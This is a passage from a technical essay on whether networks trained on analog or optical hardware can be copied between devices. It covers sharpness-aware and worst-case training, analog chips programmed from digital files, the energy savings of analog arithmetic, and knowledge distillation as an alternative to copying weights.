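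Parts can also affect each other. In optical chips that use tiny heaters to set their weights, each heater slightly warms its neighbours, so changing one weight also changes the effect of nearby weights. A chip with 1,000 settings has 499,500 pairs that might interact. Most of those interactions are probably negligible, but someone has to find out which ones matter.

Finally, the measurements go out of date. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that a temperature change of 0.2°C could reduce an optical network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99% to 67%. Weights drift too, and after enough drift a device differs from its earlier self much as B differs from A. Keeping it working then means solving a copying problem, so techniques that make a network tolerate drift may also make it easier to move to another device.

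### A test of moving weights between devices

The same Hong Kong group ran the most direct test of copying. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated a network that recognises handwritten digits. Ordinary digital layers process the image first, and then an optical layer classifies it. The optical layer is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam of light, delay one part, and recombine the two. The delay controls how much light leaves through each exit, so it acts as a weight. Each simulated device had its own random errors in how its splitters divided the light and in its initial delays.

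The network, first trained in software on a perfect version of the mesh, reached 97.4% accuracy there and 69.1% on a faulty device. Physics-aware training with the faulty device in the loop then reached only 67.7%, because its digital model was the perfect mesh, which was too different from the real one to give useful gradients. Dual-adaptive training, a variant that adds six small networks to predict the device's errors, raised accuracy to 92.3%.

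Next, they loaded the weights from dual-adaptive training onto other simulated devices with different random errors. When those errors were large, accuracy fell to 58.6%. Guessing would give 10%, so much of what the network had learned transferred. But accuracy was about ten points lower than the 69.1% from training on no particular device. Training the network on one device's errors had made it less suitable for the others, as Hinton's account predicts.

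Sharpness-aware training avoided nearly all of this loss. Combined with physics-aware training, it reached 96.1% on the original device and 95.2% on the others.

The reason is how the loss changes around the final settings. Training adjusts the settings to lower the loss, but a low point can be a narrow pit or the floor of a wide valley. The two may work equally well on the original device. A second device effectively shifts every setting a little, which raises the loss much more in a pit than in a valley.

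Near a minimum, a shift of size d raises the loss by up to about ½λd², where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Xu and colleagues measured a λ of 246 after dual-adaptive training and 0.39 after sharpness-aware training. By this formula, a shift of 0.1 in the worst direction would raise the loss by about 1.2 in the first network and 0.002 in the second.

To find a flat minimum, sharpness-aware training looks for settings that minimise both the loss and its slope nearby. Calculating this directly would be expensive, so each update uses a shortcut:

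1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current settings, Θ.
2. Take a short step uphill, to Θ′ = Θ + r∇L(Θ)/‖∇L(Θ)‖, where r is the length of the step.
3. Calculate the gradient again at Θ′.
4. Return to Θ and move it against this second gradient: Θ ← Θ − η∇L(Θ′).

In a narrow pit, the short step uphill reaches a steep wall, where the second gradient is large enough to push the settings out of the pit. In a wide valley the second gradient is small, so the settings stay. Every update requires this second gradient calculation. In training done entirely in software, it raised the training time from 292 to 387 seconds, while dual-adaptive training took 1,295 seconds.

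This result weakens the claim that training on a device necessarily binds a network to it. Of the two methods used to train on the same faulty hardware, only one produced weights that failed on other devices. But the test conditions were favourable to copying. The digital layers, which extract the features of each image, were copied without error. The optical devices shared the same layout, and their errors were fixed and of two known kinds. Errors would have more chances to build up in a network with many analog layers.

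Xu and colleagues also ran physical experiments, but these tested modelling errors and changes after installation rather than transfer from one trained device to another. One used a chip whose weights are set by microrings, tiny loops of silicon that respond to particular wavelengths of light. The researchers measured one ring and assumed that the others behaved identically. At the temperature at which they had measured it, standard training gave 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and sharpness-aware training gave 97%. When they varied the temperature between 21°C and 23°C, the standard network fell as low as 7%, while the sharpness-aware network stayed accurate. With no temperature control in a 20°C room, the standard network reached 52% and the sharpness-aware network 91%. In a separate setup, the researchers rotated a display by one degree relative to the component that applied the weights.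 Accuracy fell from 98% to 43% with standard training but did not fall with sharpness-aware training.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), researchers tuned the parameters of a learning process separately on each of three chips and then tried every set on every chip. All nine combinations learned to play a game about equally well. However, these parameters controlled how the chips learned, and each chip learned the game afresh. The experiment shows that tuned learning parameters can be moved between chips, which would help someone who had to train a very large number of devices, but it does not show that what one chip has learned can be copied to another.

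### Training for the worst chip

Sharpness-aware training makes weights that tolerate errors. Another approach corrects the errors exactly, but it has to handle cases the two-input example left out, where B physically cannot reach the setting it needs. If B's dial stopped at 1, it could not be set to 1.111, however carefully B was measured.

Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022), in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, solved this for simulated optical meshes by training on the worst chip that a factory might produce. Each interferometer has two beam splitters, whose errors are α and β. A perfect interferometer can produce any phase shift θ from 0 to π. A faulty one can imitate it exactly, apart from corrections at its outputs, only if

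2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|

Suppose the factory guarantees that neither error exceeds ε. The researchers define a "maximally faulty" interferometer with α = 2ε and β = 0, which can reach only the range from 4ε to π − 4ε. Every interferometer within the guarantee can reach at least that range. If ε is 0.05, the range is 0.20 to 2.94, instead of 0 to 3.14. A network trained within these limits will fit every chip the factory sells.

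The settings still differ from chip to chip. Someone either measures each chip's errors and calculates the right settings, or lets the chip adjust itself until it performs the required operation. Neither method involves retraining, and in principle the transfer is exact. The training happens in software, so the maximally faulty chip does not have to exist.

But a narrower range also rules out some networks. In simulations with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the method matched or beat two other ways of correcting errors, up to error levels of 35%. Typical splitters have errors of about 2%. On handwritten Japanese characters, the method did noticeably worse as errors grew, though it stayed within a percentage point of the best alternative up to an error level of 10%. Just above 35%, the permitted range shrinks to a single value and the network can no longer learn.

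The method of Vadlamani and colleagues requires information that Hinton wanted manufacturers to do without: an equation for how each part fails, a limit on the size of the failure, and a way to calibrate each chip. If nobody had measured the parts, the worst case to train for would be unknown.

### Analog chips that start from a file

Companies that build analog AI chips mostly avoid the problem of copying from one chip to another, because they don't train on the chips. According to Ulmann and colleagues, running a trained network can account for more than 90% of its total energy use and cost, so engineers mainly design analog hardware for that job. They can train the network on digital hardware, keep a digital master copy, and program each chip from it.

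The American company Mythic, for example, makes chips that store weights in flash memory and multiply signals by them in analog form. Mythic says a customer starts with a network trained in the usual way, typically with 32-bit numbers. Its software converts those to 8-bit integers and produces a file with everything needed to program the chip. Customers who need more accuracy can first retrain the network to tolerate analog errors. If a chip fails, the customer can load the file onto another one.

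These are real products, although small ones by the standards of language models. Mythic offers its M1 chip for evaluation, according to its page *How it works*, and *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists a larger Mythic chip, the Vanguard M2, for 2027. An earlier chip, the M1076, holds 79.69 million 8-bit weights, according to IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, the announcement of a talk by Mythic's technology chief. GPT-3 would fill about 2,200 of them. In an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, described the analog part as a matrix multiplier that handles 95% of the problem and leaves the rest to digital circuits. A competitor, TetraMem, has just finished designing a chip for up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, as Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. A 4-bit parameter has only 16 possible values, so a file can specify it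 exactly even if the chip's material can't store it exactly.

A chip programmed from a master copy may still work poorly. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated copying ordinary models onto resistive memory without preparation. One day after programming, the average score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, had dropped from 74.4% to 27.0% on four standard tests. An image-recognition model had dropped from 84.5% to 37.4%. Device errors caused part of these drops, and the low-precision converters that turn each array's output back into digital numbers caused much of the rest.

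IBM's Analog Foundation Models deal with this through advance training. According to Karfakis and Gupta, developers simulate analog errors during training so that the model learns to tolerate them. This takes billions of extra training tokens (words or pieces of words), but developers don't have to repeat it for each chip. In a simulation based on IBM's test conditions, this training raised the score of the language model Phi-3-mini from 72.9% to 79.7%, and that of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 36.4% to 45.5%.

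Karfakis and Gupta got most of the same benefit without retraining, scoring 78.4% and 42.8% on the two models. They rearrange the calculation so that analog errors do less harm. An array has to fit all its weights into one range of conductances, so a single large weight forces the others into a small part of that range, where the same physical error matters more. Suppose one weight in a group of 64 is 8 and the rest are 0. A mathematical rotation can turn these into 64 weights of size 1, so the conductances have to cover a range of weights only one-eighth as large. Digital circuits then reverse the rotation, so the answer would be unchanged if the devices had no errors. With device errors, the error in the answer is about one-eighth as large as it would be without the rotation.

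With this and some related changes, Phi-4 recovered to 72.2% and the image model to 82.9%. The image models in the study lost at most 1.7 percentage points over five days without reprogramming. The method uses typical figures for the type of memory rather than measurements of each chip, so the same prepared file could go to every chip of that type. But small language models still lost noticeable accuracy, and all these results come from simulation.

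Tests with real chips show larger losses. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 16 flash-based analog chips for the multiplications in the main layers of several language models, and digital processors for the rest. When a chip had a defective column, their software moved the affected weights to a spare column and recorded the change in a database. Each chip therefore needed its own map of these changes, though the weights all came from one master copy.

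Llama-3-8B solved 74.8% of a set of school mathematics problems on digital hardware and 51.2% with the analog chips. It writes one token at a time and cannot go back, so an early error caused by the hardware affects everything that follows. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, starts with blanks and first fills in the ones it predicts with the most confidence. Its score fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. With twice as many rounds of filling in, its score fell only from 74.1% to 71.2%, but each answer took about twice the time and energy. A model's designers can therefore make it easier to copy before anyone chooses a chip, though running it then takes more time and energy.

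Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated a mixture of copying and on-chip learning. They programmed pretrained weights once from a digital copy and kept them fixed, then added much smaller sets of weights, called adapters, and trained those on the analog arrays. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of fixed weights, the adapter consists of two strips of 8 by 4,096, which is about 0.4% as many weights.

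Losing that chip would lose only the adapter, but a small adapter can make a large difference. In a real device of this kind, the adapter might be the part its owner values most, and it would exist nowhere else. On a set of factual questions, Llama-3.2-1B under analog noise scored 7% without an adapter and up to 24% with one and some correction of its inputs. These are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words in each answer match those in the correct one. Some of the gain came from knowledge of the task and some from compensation for the hardware, but the experiment does not separate the two.

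### Impossible, or a few years' engineering?

People who discuss Hinton's idea online disagree about how serious the copying problem is. Some think a few hundred engineers could solve it in a few years, if anyone ever needed to. An engineer could add connections between groups of layers, send in slightly different test signals, and use the changes in output to reconstruct the weights one group at a time. All later devices could be programmed from the resulting digital copy, so the weights would have to be extracted only once per model. Others largely agree, but expect extraction to become harder as designs become denser and more like brains.

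The time needed to copy a device strongly supports the engineering side. Measuring each of a trillion weights once would take 17 minutes, a delay that makes one-at-a-time training hopeless but is trivial for copying a valuable model once. Noise would make copying slower, because each weight would need repeated measurements. Averaging them reduces random error by the square root of their number, so ten times the precision would take 100 times as long, or about 28 hours. That would still be acceptable if the device did not drift much in the meantime.

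How precise the copy has to be depends on the model. Feng and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B could tolerate random errors of about 3% in each weight before its score on the mathematics problems fell by 2%, while LLaDA-8B could tolerate about 9%. The gains of devices A and B were off by 10% to 20%, so copying their settings directly would be too imprecise for either model. Measuring the gains to within a few percent would be enough if the devices were as simple as A and B.

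This estimate assumes that each measurement can isolate one weight, which requires the extra connections. These connections need converters to turn analog signals into numbers. Ulmann and colleagues warn that such converters can take more energy and space than the analog computation itself, but that applies to chips that convert signals constantly. Copying is rare, so a chip could share one slow converter among all its weights and switch it off afterwards. The space for the wiring would still add to the cost of a device that is supposed to sell for a dollar.

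There is also a commercial argument that nobody would build a device whose weights can't be read. Developers like to run many copies of a model at once and combine what the copies learn, which requires reading the weights precisely. This argument is convincing for a company training a frontier model. It is less convincing for a cheap sensor or toaster that only has to learn its own job, because the maker might leave out the readout circuits to save money.

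The engineering side is right about analog chips like those on sale today. Their makers know the layout, can set the weights and already have those weights in a file. The makers' main difficulty is that copies lose accuracy, and several methods reduce that loss. Copying a chip without its maker's help would be harder.

### How mortality comes in degrees

The experiments fit a sliding scale better than Kleiner's sharp line between mortal and immortal computation. A device could be placed on that scale by how much performance survives a direct copy and how much work it takes to restore the rest, though none of these papers proposes this. Xu and colleagues' network kept about 59% of its advantage over guessing when moved to a new device after dual-adaptive training, and about 99% after sharpness-aware training. A network is barely mortal if a few measurements can restore the lost performance,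 but it is mortal for practical purposes if restoring it takes as much work as training from scratch, even if a direct copy would do slightly better than guessing.

Where a device falls on this scale depends partly on choices its designers make for other reasons. They may train on the device to save energy, leave out readout circuits to save space, or skip sharpness-aware training because nobody plans to move the weights. Each of these choices makes the device more mortal. Keeping a digital record of the weights during training makes it less so.

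However, some of it may not be a choice. All the transfers described here were between devices with the same layout, so each weight on one had a counterpart on the other that differed only in its behaviour. The grown hardware that Hinton imagined might also differ in its connections. If device B lacks a connection that is important in device A, there is no gain to measure or setting to correct. An engineer would first have to find out how both devices were wired, and might then discover that B could do the same job only with completely different weights. Nobody in the work discussed here has tried to copy a network between two devices like that.

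## How much energy could it save?

Hinton was willing to give up the ability to copy a model between machines because he expected analog hardware to be cheaper to make and to use far less energy. A single multiplication can take much less energy in an analog array than in digital circuits, but multiplication is only part of what a computer does. An analog chip programmed from a digital master copy can also save most of the same energy without being mortal.

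### One multiplication, done two ways

A digital circuit multiplies two numbers much as children learn to at school, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding the results in the right columns. For 5 × 6, which is 101 × 110 in binary, that means nine one-digit products. Two n-bit numbers need n² one-digit products and a similar number of additions, so two 16-bit numbers need 256 products. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his Queen's University lecture, Hinton said analog hardware needs roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication, which suggests he had 16-bit numbers in mind.

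Each of these operations switches transistors, and each switch uses energy in proportion to CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wires and transistors hold per volt) and V is the signal voltage. Mead (2023) explains in *Neuromorphic Engineering* that capacitance fell as engineers made transistors and wires smaller. Voltage is harder to reduce. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers can no longer lower a transistor's turn-on voltage in proportion to its size. A digital signal also has to stay far enough above the noise that a 0 is never mistaken for a 1.

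In an analog array, a single resistor does each multiplication. With conductance G and voltage V, it passes a current of GV and gives off GV²t joules of heat in t seconds. A memristor of 50 microsiemens read at 0.2 volts, which are typical values for the devices of Renaudineau and colleagues, gives off two millionths of a watt. If reading it takes 10 nanoseconds, the multiplication uses 0.02 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The addition uses no extra energy because the currents merge on a shared wire.

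Reading time matters as much as voltage. Renaudineau and colleagues' laboratory equipment took 15 microseconds per reading, which used 30 picojoules for the same memristor, 1,500 times as much. An analog array therefore saves energy only if the circuits around it can read a small current quickly. But the array has a separate part for every weight, so it doesn't need to run a few multipliers at high speed to get through billions of operations. That helps because, as Ulmann and colleagues explain, doubling a digital chip's clock speed from 3 to 6 gigahertz typically more than doubles its power use.

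Hinton's factor of 256 also assumes more precision than analog circuits usually have. If an analog product is accurate only to about 4 bits, the fair digital comparison is a 4-bit multiplication, which takes 16 one-digit products. Gaining one more bit of analog precision by repeating a measurement takes four times the energy, because halving the random error requires four times as many readings. A digital circuit that goes from 8 to 9 bits needs 81 one-digit products instead of 64, an increase of 27%. Analog multiplication therefore has its largest advantage at low precision, which many neural networks can tolerate.

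### The brain as evidence

Hinton often points to the brain as proof that intelligence can run on little power. An unofficial summary on the website DasarpAI of one of his talks compares the megawatts used to train a large model with the roughly 30 watts used by a brain.

That comparison is between rates of energy use, and training a model takes much less time than growing up. A 100-day training run at 10 megawatts would use 24,000 megawatt-hours, while a 30-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. The run draws more than 300,000 times as much power as the brain but uses only about 4,600 times as much energy. The developer can also copy the finished model for millions of users, whereas somebody has to teach each brain or mortal computer separately.

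The brain shows that a physical system can reason, see and speak on about as much power as a dim light bulb, but it doesn't show which of its features are responsible. Brains keep memory and computation in the same place, connect neurons in three dimensions, and leave most neurons quiet at any moment. This low activity could matter a great deal. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) reports that brain-inspired chips can use extremely little energy when few of their units are active, but lose this advantage as activity increases. Digital chips can also skip inactive units. One person's connection strengths would be useless to somebody else, but nothing in the comparison suggests that this makes brains efficient. It may simply be a side effect of how brains grow.

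### Three sources of saving

Hinton's proposal combines analog arithmetic with two other ways to save energy or money: moving less data, and tolerating imprecise, cheaply made parts.

In a household device, the largest energy saving could come from moving less data. An ordinary computer keeps its weights in memory and moves them to a processor, and Xu, Banerjee and Gupta note that moving a byte can take more energy than calculating with it. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion weights about once for every token it writes. At 4 bits per weight, a digital version of Hinton's talking toaster running GPT-3 would have to move 700 billion bits per token. If moving each bit took 5 picojoules, the toaster would use 3.5 joules per token just to move its weights, or 35 watts at ten tokens a second, whereas Hinton allowed it a few watts for everything.

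An analog array leaves the weights where they are. Renaudineau and colleagues base their energy estimates on the measured efficiency of an earlier memristor chip, which works out to 0.035 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, including conversion back to digital form. At that rate, the toaster's multiplications would take 0.06 watts. The chip's efficiency was measured with 2-bit inputs. Using 8-bit inputs might take four passes and about 0.24 watts, which is still well within Hinton's limit. The toaster is therefore implausible for reasons other than the energy its multiplications would take.

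A busy data centre would save less energy by using analog arrays because it can already fetch each weight once and use it for 100 people's requests. This cuts the energy for moving weights from 3.5 joules per token to 0.035. Grouping requests this way makes people wait longer and takes more memory, but it gives digital chips much of the saving that analog arrays could offer.

Neither analog arithmetic nor reduced data movement requires mortal computation. Mythic's chips provide both while running models loaded from a file. Digital designers can also reduce data movement by placing more memory on the processor chip, without any analog parts.

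Tolerating imprecise parts could save energy by allowing circuits to run at lower voltages. Suppose manufacturing differences shift a circuit's signals by 20 millivolts. With 1-volt signals, the error is 2%. Reducing the signals to 0.2 volts would cut the energy of each switch by a factor of 25, since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, but the same 20 millivolts would then be a 10% error. Feng and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B can tolerate random weight errors of about 3%. If the circuit errors carried over directly into the weights, a copied model would work at 1 volt but fail at 0.2 volts. A model that had learned on the device could have compensated for the error.

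Mortal computation can provide this saving only where it isn't worthwhile to measure the parts and correct the copied weights. The saving also applies only to errors that stay the same. Noise that changes from moment to moment gives a network nothing fixed to learn, so tolerating it doesn't bind the network to one device.

The other part of this saving is in manufacturing. In the talk covered by *We will see a completely new type of computer*, Hinton suggested growing computers instead of building them in chip plants. This could save a great deal of money even if the computers used no less electricity when running. Nobody has grown a useful computer this way, so there are no measured costs to compare with those of a chip plant.

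### The case for physics-based chips

Aifer and colleagues argue more broadly for hardware that doesn't suppress the natural physical behaviour of its components. Designers of conventional application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one kind of job, try to make each component behave in four ideal ways. Its output should depend only on its present inputs, signals should pass through it in one direction, the same inputs should always give the same output, and it should keep time with the rest of the chip. Real components are also affected by past signals, influence the parts that feed them, and pick up noise. Suppressing these effects takes time, energy and extra circuitry, and these demands increase as the behaviour gets closer to the ideal.

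A physics-based ASIC runs algorithms that can do without some of those guarantees. Multiplication may take tens or hundreds of transistors in a conventional chip, but only a handful of components in a circuit that uses its own physics to multiply. Diffusion-based image generators could also use less energy on such hardware, because they need random numbers. A digital chip uses energy to suppress noise and then uses more to calculate artificial randomness, while a noisy analog circuit could supply randomness directly.

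Aifer and colleagues use a NOT gate, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, to suggest how much physical activity ordinary chips waste. Simulating the gate's changing voltages can take millions of arithmetic operations, although the gate performs only one logical operation. But they warn against treating that ratio as an achievable speed-up, since a process can be hard to simulate without being useful for any other calculation.

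Several of them work at Normal Computing, which develops such chips, and they present their argument as a research direction that still has to overcome problems of scale. It is a good argument for analog and noisy hardware but a weaker one for mortal computation, because a chip can lack a clock, or give slightly different answers each time, and still run weights from a file if its parts respond in much the same way as those on other chips.

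### What conversion costs

Most analog arrays work inside digital systems, so they have to convert their signals. One converter turns each input number into a voltage, and another turns the current from each column into a number. An array with N rows and M columns does N × M multiplications with N input conversions and M output conversions. The conversion energy per multiplication is therefore:

E_input/M + E_output/N

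Suppose an output conversion takes 5 picojoules. With 256 rows, this adds 0.02 picojoules per multiplication, as much as the multiplication itself in the earlier example. With 16 rows, it adds 0.31 picojoules, more than 15 times as much.

Larger arrays may not save energy, because their totals vary over a wider range. Doubling the number of rows adds one bit to the output needed to represent every total exactly, and each extra bit often roughly doubles the converter's energy use. Designers can leave out the extra bits, but this reduces accuracy. When Karfakis and Gupta simulated copying ordinary models onto analog chips, low-precision converters caused much of the loss of accuracy.

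Another way to save energy is to convert between analog and digital signals less often. Colfax's *Analog AI* slides (2024) describe a chip that stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how its atoms are arranged. The chip turns each total into a pulse whose length represents its value, and can send that pulse straight to the next array. In sensing equipment, a network could take the sensor's analog signal directly. *Beyond Silicon* calls the overhead of converting such signals a "transduction tax", and notes that in some systems conversion and digital processing take most of the energy. A small device that listens for a faulty motor could avoid much of this overhead. A language model could avoid less of it, because its input and output are both digital text.

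### From one multiplication to a whole system

Suppose multiplication accounts for a fraction f of a computer's energy, and new hardware makes it k times cheaper. The rest of the computer still uses 1 − f, and multiplication now uses f/k. The whole system becomes more efficient by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

If multiplication uses 60% of a system's energy and becomes 100 times more efficient, total energy use falls to 0.4 + 0.006, or 0.406 of the original, a reduction by a factor of about 2.46. If multiplication used no energy at all, the factor would be 2.5, because the other 40% would remain. Aifer and colleagues apply this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to both running time and energy.

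| Share of energy spent on multiplication | Gain if it is 10 times cheaper | Gain if it is 100 times cheaper | Gain if it is 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Any energy that conversion adds also goes into the denominator. If the converters use 10% as much energy as the whole original computer, the gain in the first example falls from about 2.5 to 2.0, and if they use 60% as much, the analog system saves no energy.

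How much of the work an analog array can take over depends on the model. Language models use attention, which compares each new token with earlier ones by multiplying two sets of signals. Both sets change with every conversation, so neither is a fixed weight that the array could hold. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta point out that analog arrays do not naturally speed up these comparisons or the memory traffic they create. This work grows as a conversation gets longer, so the array can save a smaller share of the total energy.

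Mythic's chief executive said the analog part of its design handles 95% of the problem. If that meant 95% of the energy, the whole system could become at most 20 times more efficient, because the other 5% would remain. This would be a large improvement for a battery-powered device, but a claim that analog multiplication uses thousands of times less energy would still be misleading about the system's total energy use.

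### What the hardware figures cover

The most detailed recent energy figures come from Renaudineau and colleagues' 2026 memristor experiment. Using settings from an earlier study, they estimate that program-and-verify, the usual cycle of pulses and checks, takes 387 picojoules per update. A single unchecked pulse on their newer, low-voltage array takes 0.84 picojoules, 460 times less.

However, the larger array that learned to recognise bears used older memristors, whose pulses took 35 picojoules on average, and there the saving was a factor of 11. The factor of 460 depends on the assumption that the same training would work on the newer memristors with the same sequence of pulses.

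The second headline figure, that learning needs only 46% more energy than inference alone, also depends on a projection. One training run used about seven million update pulses, which took 251 microjoules on the array that did the learning and would take 6.0 microjoules on the newer devices. Renaudineau and colleagues estimate that the multiplications would take 13 microjoules on an efficient chip, and 6.0 is 46% of 13. With the pulses they actually used, the updates would take 19 times as much energy as the multiplications.

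| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 35 picojoules per pulse | Memristors in the array that learned | Calculated from measured conductances and pulse settings |
| 0.84 picojoules per pulse | Memristors in the newer array | Projection of the same pulses to new settings |
| 387 picojoules per update | Program-and-verify on one memristor | Calculated from an earlier study |
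| 13 microjoules per training run | Multiplications, including output conversion | Estimate from another chip's measured efficiency |
| 21 millijoules per training run | Reading the array in the laboratory | Estimate based on the slow read pulses |
| 14-fold gain in efficiency | A whole system built around phase-change chips | Projection reported by Colfax |

None of the 2026 figures covers a whole system. They leave out the workstation that calculated the updates and the software network that first processed each photograph. Renaudineau and colleagues also expect that a controller built into the chip could use more energy than the improved pulses. The phase-change figure is for a system, but it is older and partly hypothetical. Five chips held 45 million weights for speech recognition, but they had no on-chip processors or digital memory for the remaining operations, which had to run elsewhere.

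Still, the unchecked pulses come closest to a measurement of how much energy tolerating imprecision can save. Program-and-verify would have used about 2.8 millijoules for seven million updates, more than 200 times the estimated energy for multiplication. A device that learns continually would benefit greatly from avoiding this energy use.

A device that only needs finished weights would use less energy receiving a copy than learning them itself. Writing every memristor in the network once by program-and-verify would take about 3 microjoules, about a sixth of the 19 microjoules that training with the improved pulses would take, including the multiplications. The original training in software would also take energy, but any number of chips could use the resulting weights.

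However, a copied network can lose accuracy over time. When Renaudineau and colleagues wrote one of their trained networks back onto the array in the conventional way, its accuracy started at 90.07% but fell by nearly three percentage points over 25 hours, while they read every memristor every two seconds. The accuracy of the network trained with unchecked pulses stayed within about half a point. A copied network might therefore need rewriting more often, which would reduce its energy advantage.

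### Analog and digital at equal accuracy

A fair comparison would give an analog and a digital system the same task, require the same accuracy, and measure all the electricity each uses. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta recommend counting the host computer, memory and network as well as the accelerator, and stating the precision, the length of the inputs and how many requests the system handles at once. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison between an analog language model and a current digital accelerator. A mortal language model can't be compared this way yet because nobody has built one.

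Rated efficiencies give only a rough idea of the savings. The memristor chip behind the 13-microjoule estimate performs 57.5 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a digital processor from 2022, is rated at about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The memristor chip's figure is about 20 times higher, but it is for 4-bit weights and 2-bit inputs. A digital circuit would need only 8 one-bit products to multiply those, compared with 64 for two 8-bit numbers. Adjusting for this difference reduces the advantage to about 2.5 times. The H100 figure also covers a complete processor, and newer digital chips are more efficient.

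Recovering lost accuracy can reduce the remaining energy advantage. On analog chips, Feng and colleagues' diffusion language model needed twice as many rounds, which took about twice the energy, to match its score on digital hardware. An analog system that used one-tenth as much energy per round as a digital one would then use one-fifth as much per answer.

The bear experiment had a similar hidden overhead. The forward-forward network averaged 89.5% accuracy with 4,032 weights stored in memristors. In ordinary software, a one-layer network with only 128 weights reached 93.3% on the same photographs. A digital chip could therefore use 31 times as much energy per multiplication as the memristor hardware and still use no more in total. At its rated efficiency, the H100 would use about 20 times as much per multiplication, although no network this small could keep such a large processor busy.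 When Renaudineau and colleagues trained a 128-weight network on memristors, it averaged 69.5%. The larger memristor networks needed some of their extra weights to make up for unreliable parts, and each of those weights adds a multiplication to every answer.

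## How can knowledge be passed on without copying weights?

Hinton proposes passing on a mortal computer's knowledge through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs and so doesn't require copying the teacher's weights. He had worked on the method at Google years earlier, as a way to move what a large digital network had learned into a smaller one that needed less computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, and that it is more useful to think of that knowledge as a way of turning inputs into outputs. On that view, two devices with different weights have the same knowledge if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

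### What the wrong answers reveal

A network that recognises handwritten digits first gives each possible digit a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score for digit i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a picture of a 2 scores 10 as a "2", 4 as a "3" and 1 as a "7", and ignore the other digits. At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At T = 4, they are 75%, 17% and 8%. The order hasn't changed, but the two small probabilities are now large enough to affect the student's training.

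An ordinary label identifies the picture only as a 2. The teacher's probabilities also show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, while another 2 might look more like a 7. Over thousands of pictures, the student learns in detail which shapes the teacher treats as similar, and so how the teacher will probably classify new pictures.

The student sees the same picture, calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature, and changes its weights to lower this loss:

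L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. The loss is lowest when they are equal. Its gradient with respect to the student's score zᵢ is T(qᵢ − pᵢ), so if the student gives "3" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 17%, training raises the student's score for "3". Without the factor T², the gradients would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T² as the temperature rose. Keeping their size steady makes it easier to add an ordinary loss for the correct label, which Hinton and colleagues found helpful as long as that loss had much less weight.

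"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" first describes an experiment in which a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network was trained with measures against overfitting and the smaller one's ordinary training had none.

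A second experiment shows more clearly how much information is in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. The researchers removed every 3 from the pictures they used to teach the student. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its general tendency to treat 3s as unlikely. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits. But when the student saw only 7s and 8s, it got 13.2% of the test wrong even after a similar correction. The teaching examples can therefore leave out some of what the teacher knows, as long as they cover a good range of it.

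### Teaching a device with different physics

The distillation loss depends only on the outputs of the teacher and the student, not on how either works internally, so distillation should work between devices whose parts behave differently.

In the earlier example, device A has learned to add its two inputs, and device B has different gains. If B starts with A's settings and both devices receive inputs of 1 and 0, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.75. B then raises its first setting to 1.111, where its output matches A's. Repeating this with inputs of 0 and 1 brings B's second setting to 0.909. An engineer could calculate the same two settings by measuring B's gains, but this method doesn't require those measurements. B only needs a way to reduce the measurable error at its output, and it could do this by changing its settings slightly and measuring the result.

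A and B are almost identical, but the teacher could be an optical chip and the student a grid of memristors with twice as many weights, as long as both accept the same inputs and give their answers in the same form. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) likewise defines distillation between AI agents without requiring a particular design for the teacher or the student.

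Analog hardware might suit one version of distillation. At very high temperatures, lowering the distillation loss is equivalent to lowering ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², where zᵢ is the student's score and vᵢ is the teacher's, provided each set of scores averages zero. The student can therefore match scores directly. A noisy circuit would have trouble distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but the corresponding scores differ by 6.9, which could be an ordinary difference in voltage. This advantage for analog hardware is an inference, and Hinton and colleagues note that ordinary training barely constrains the scores of very unlikely answers, so those scores may be mostly noise even in a digital teacher.

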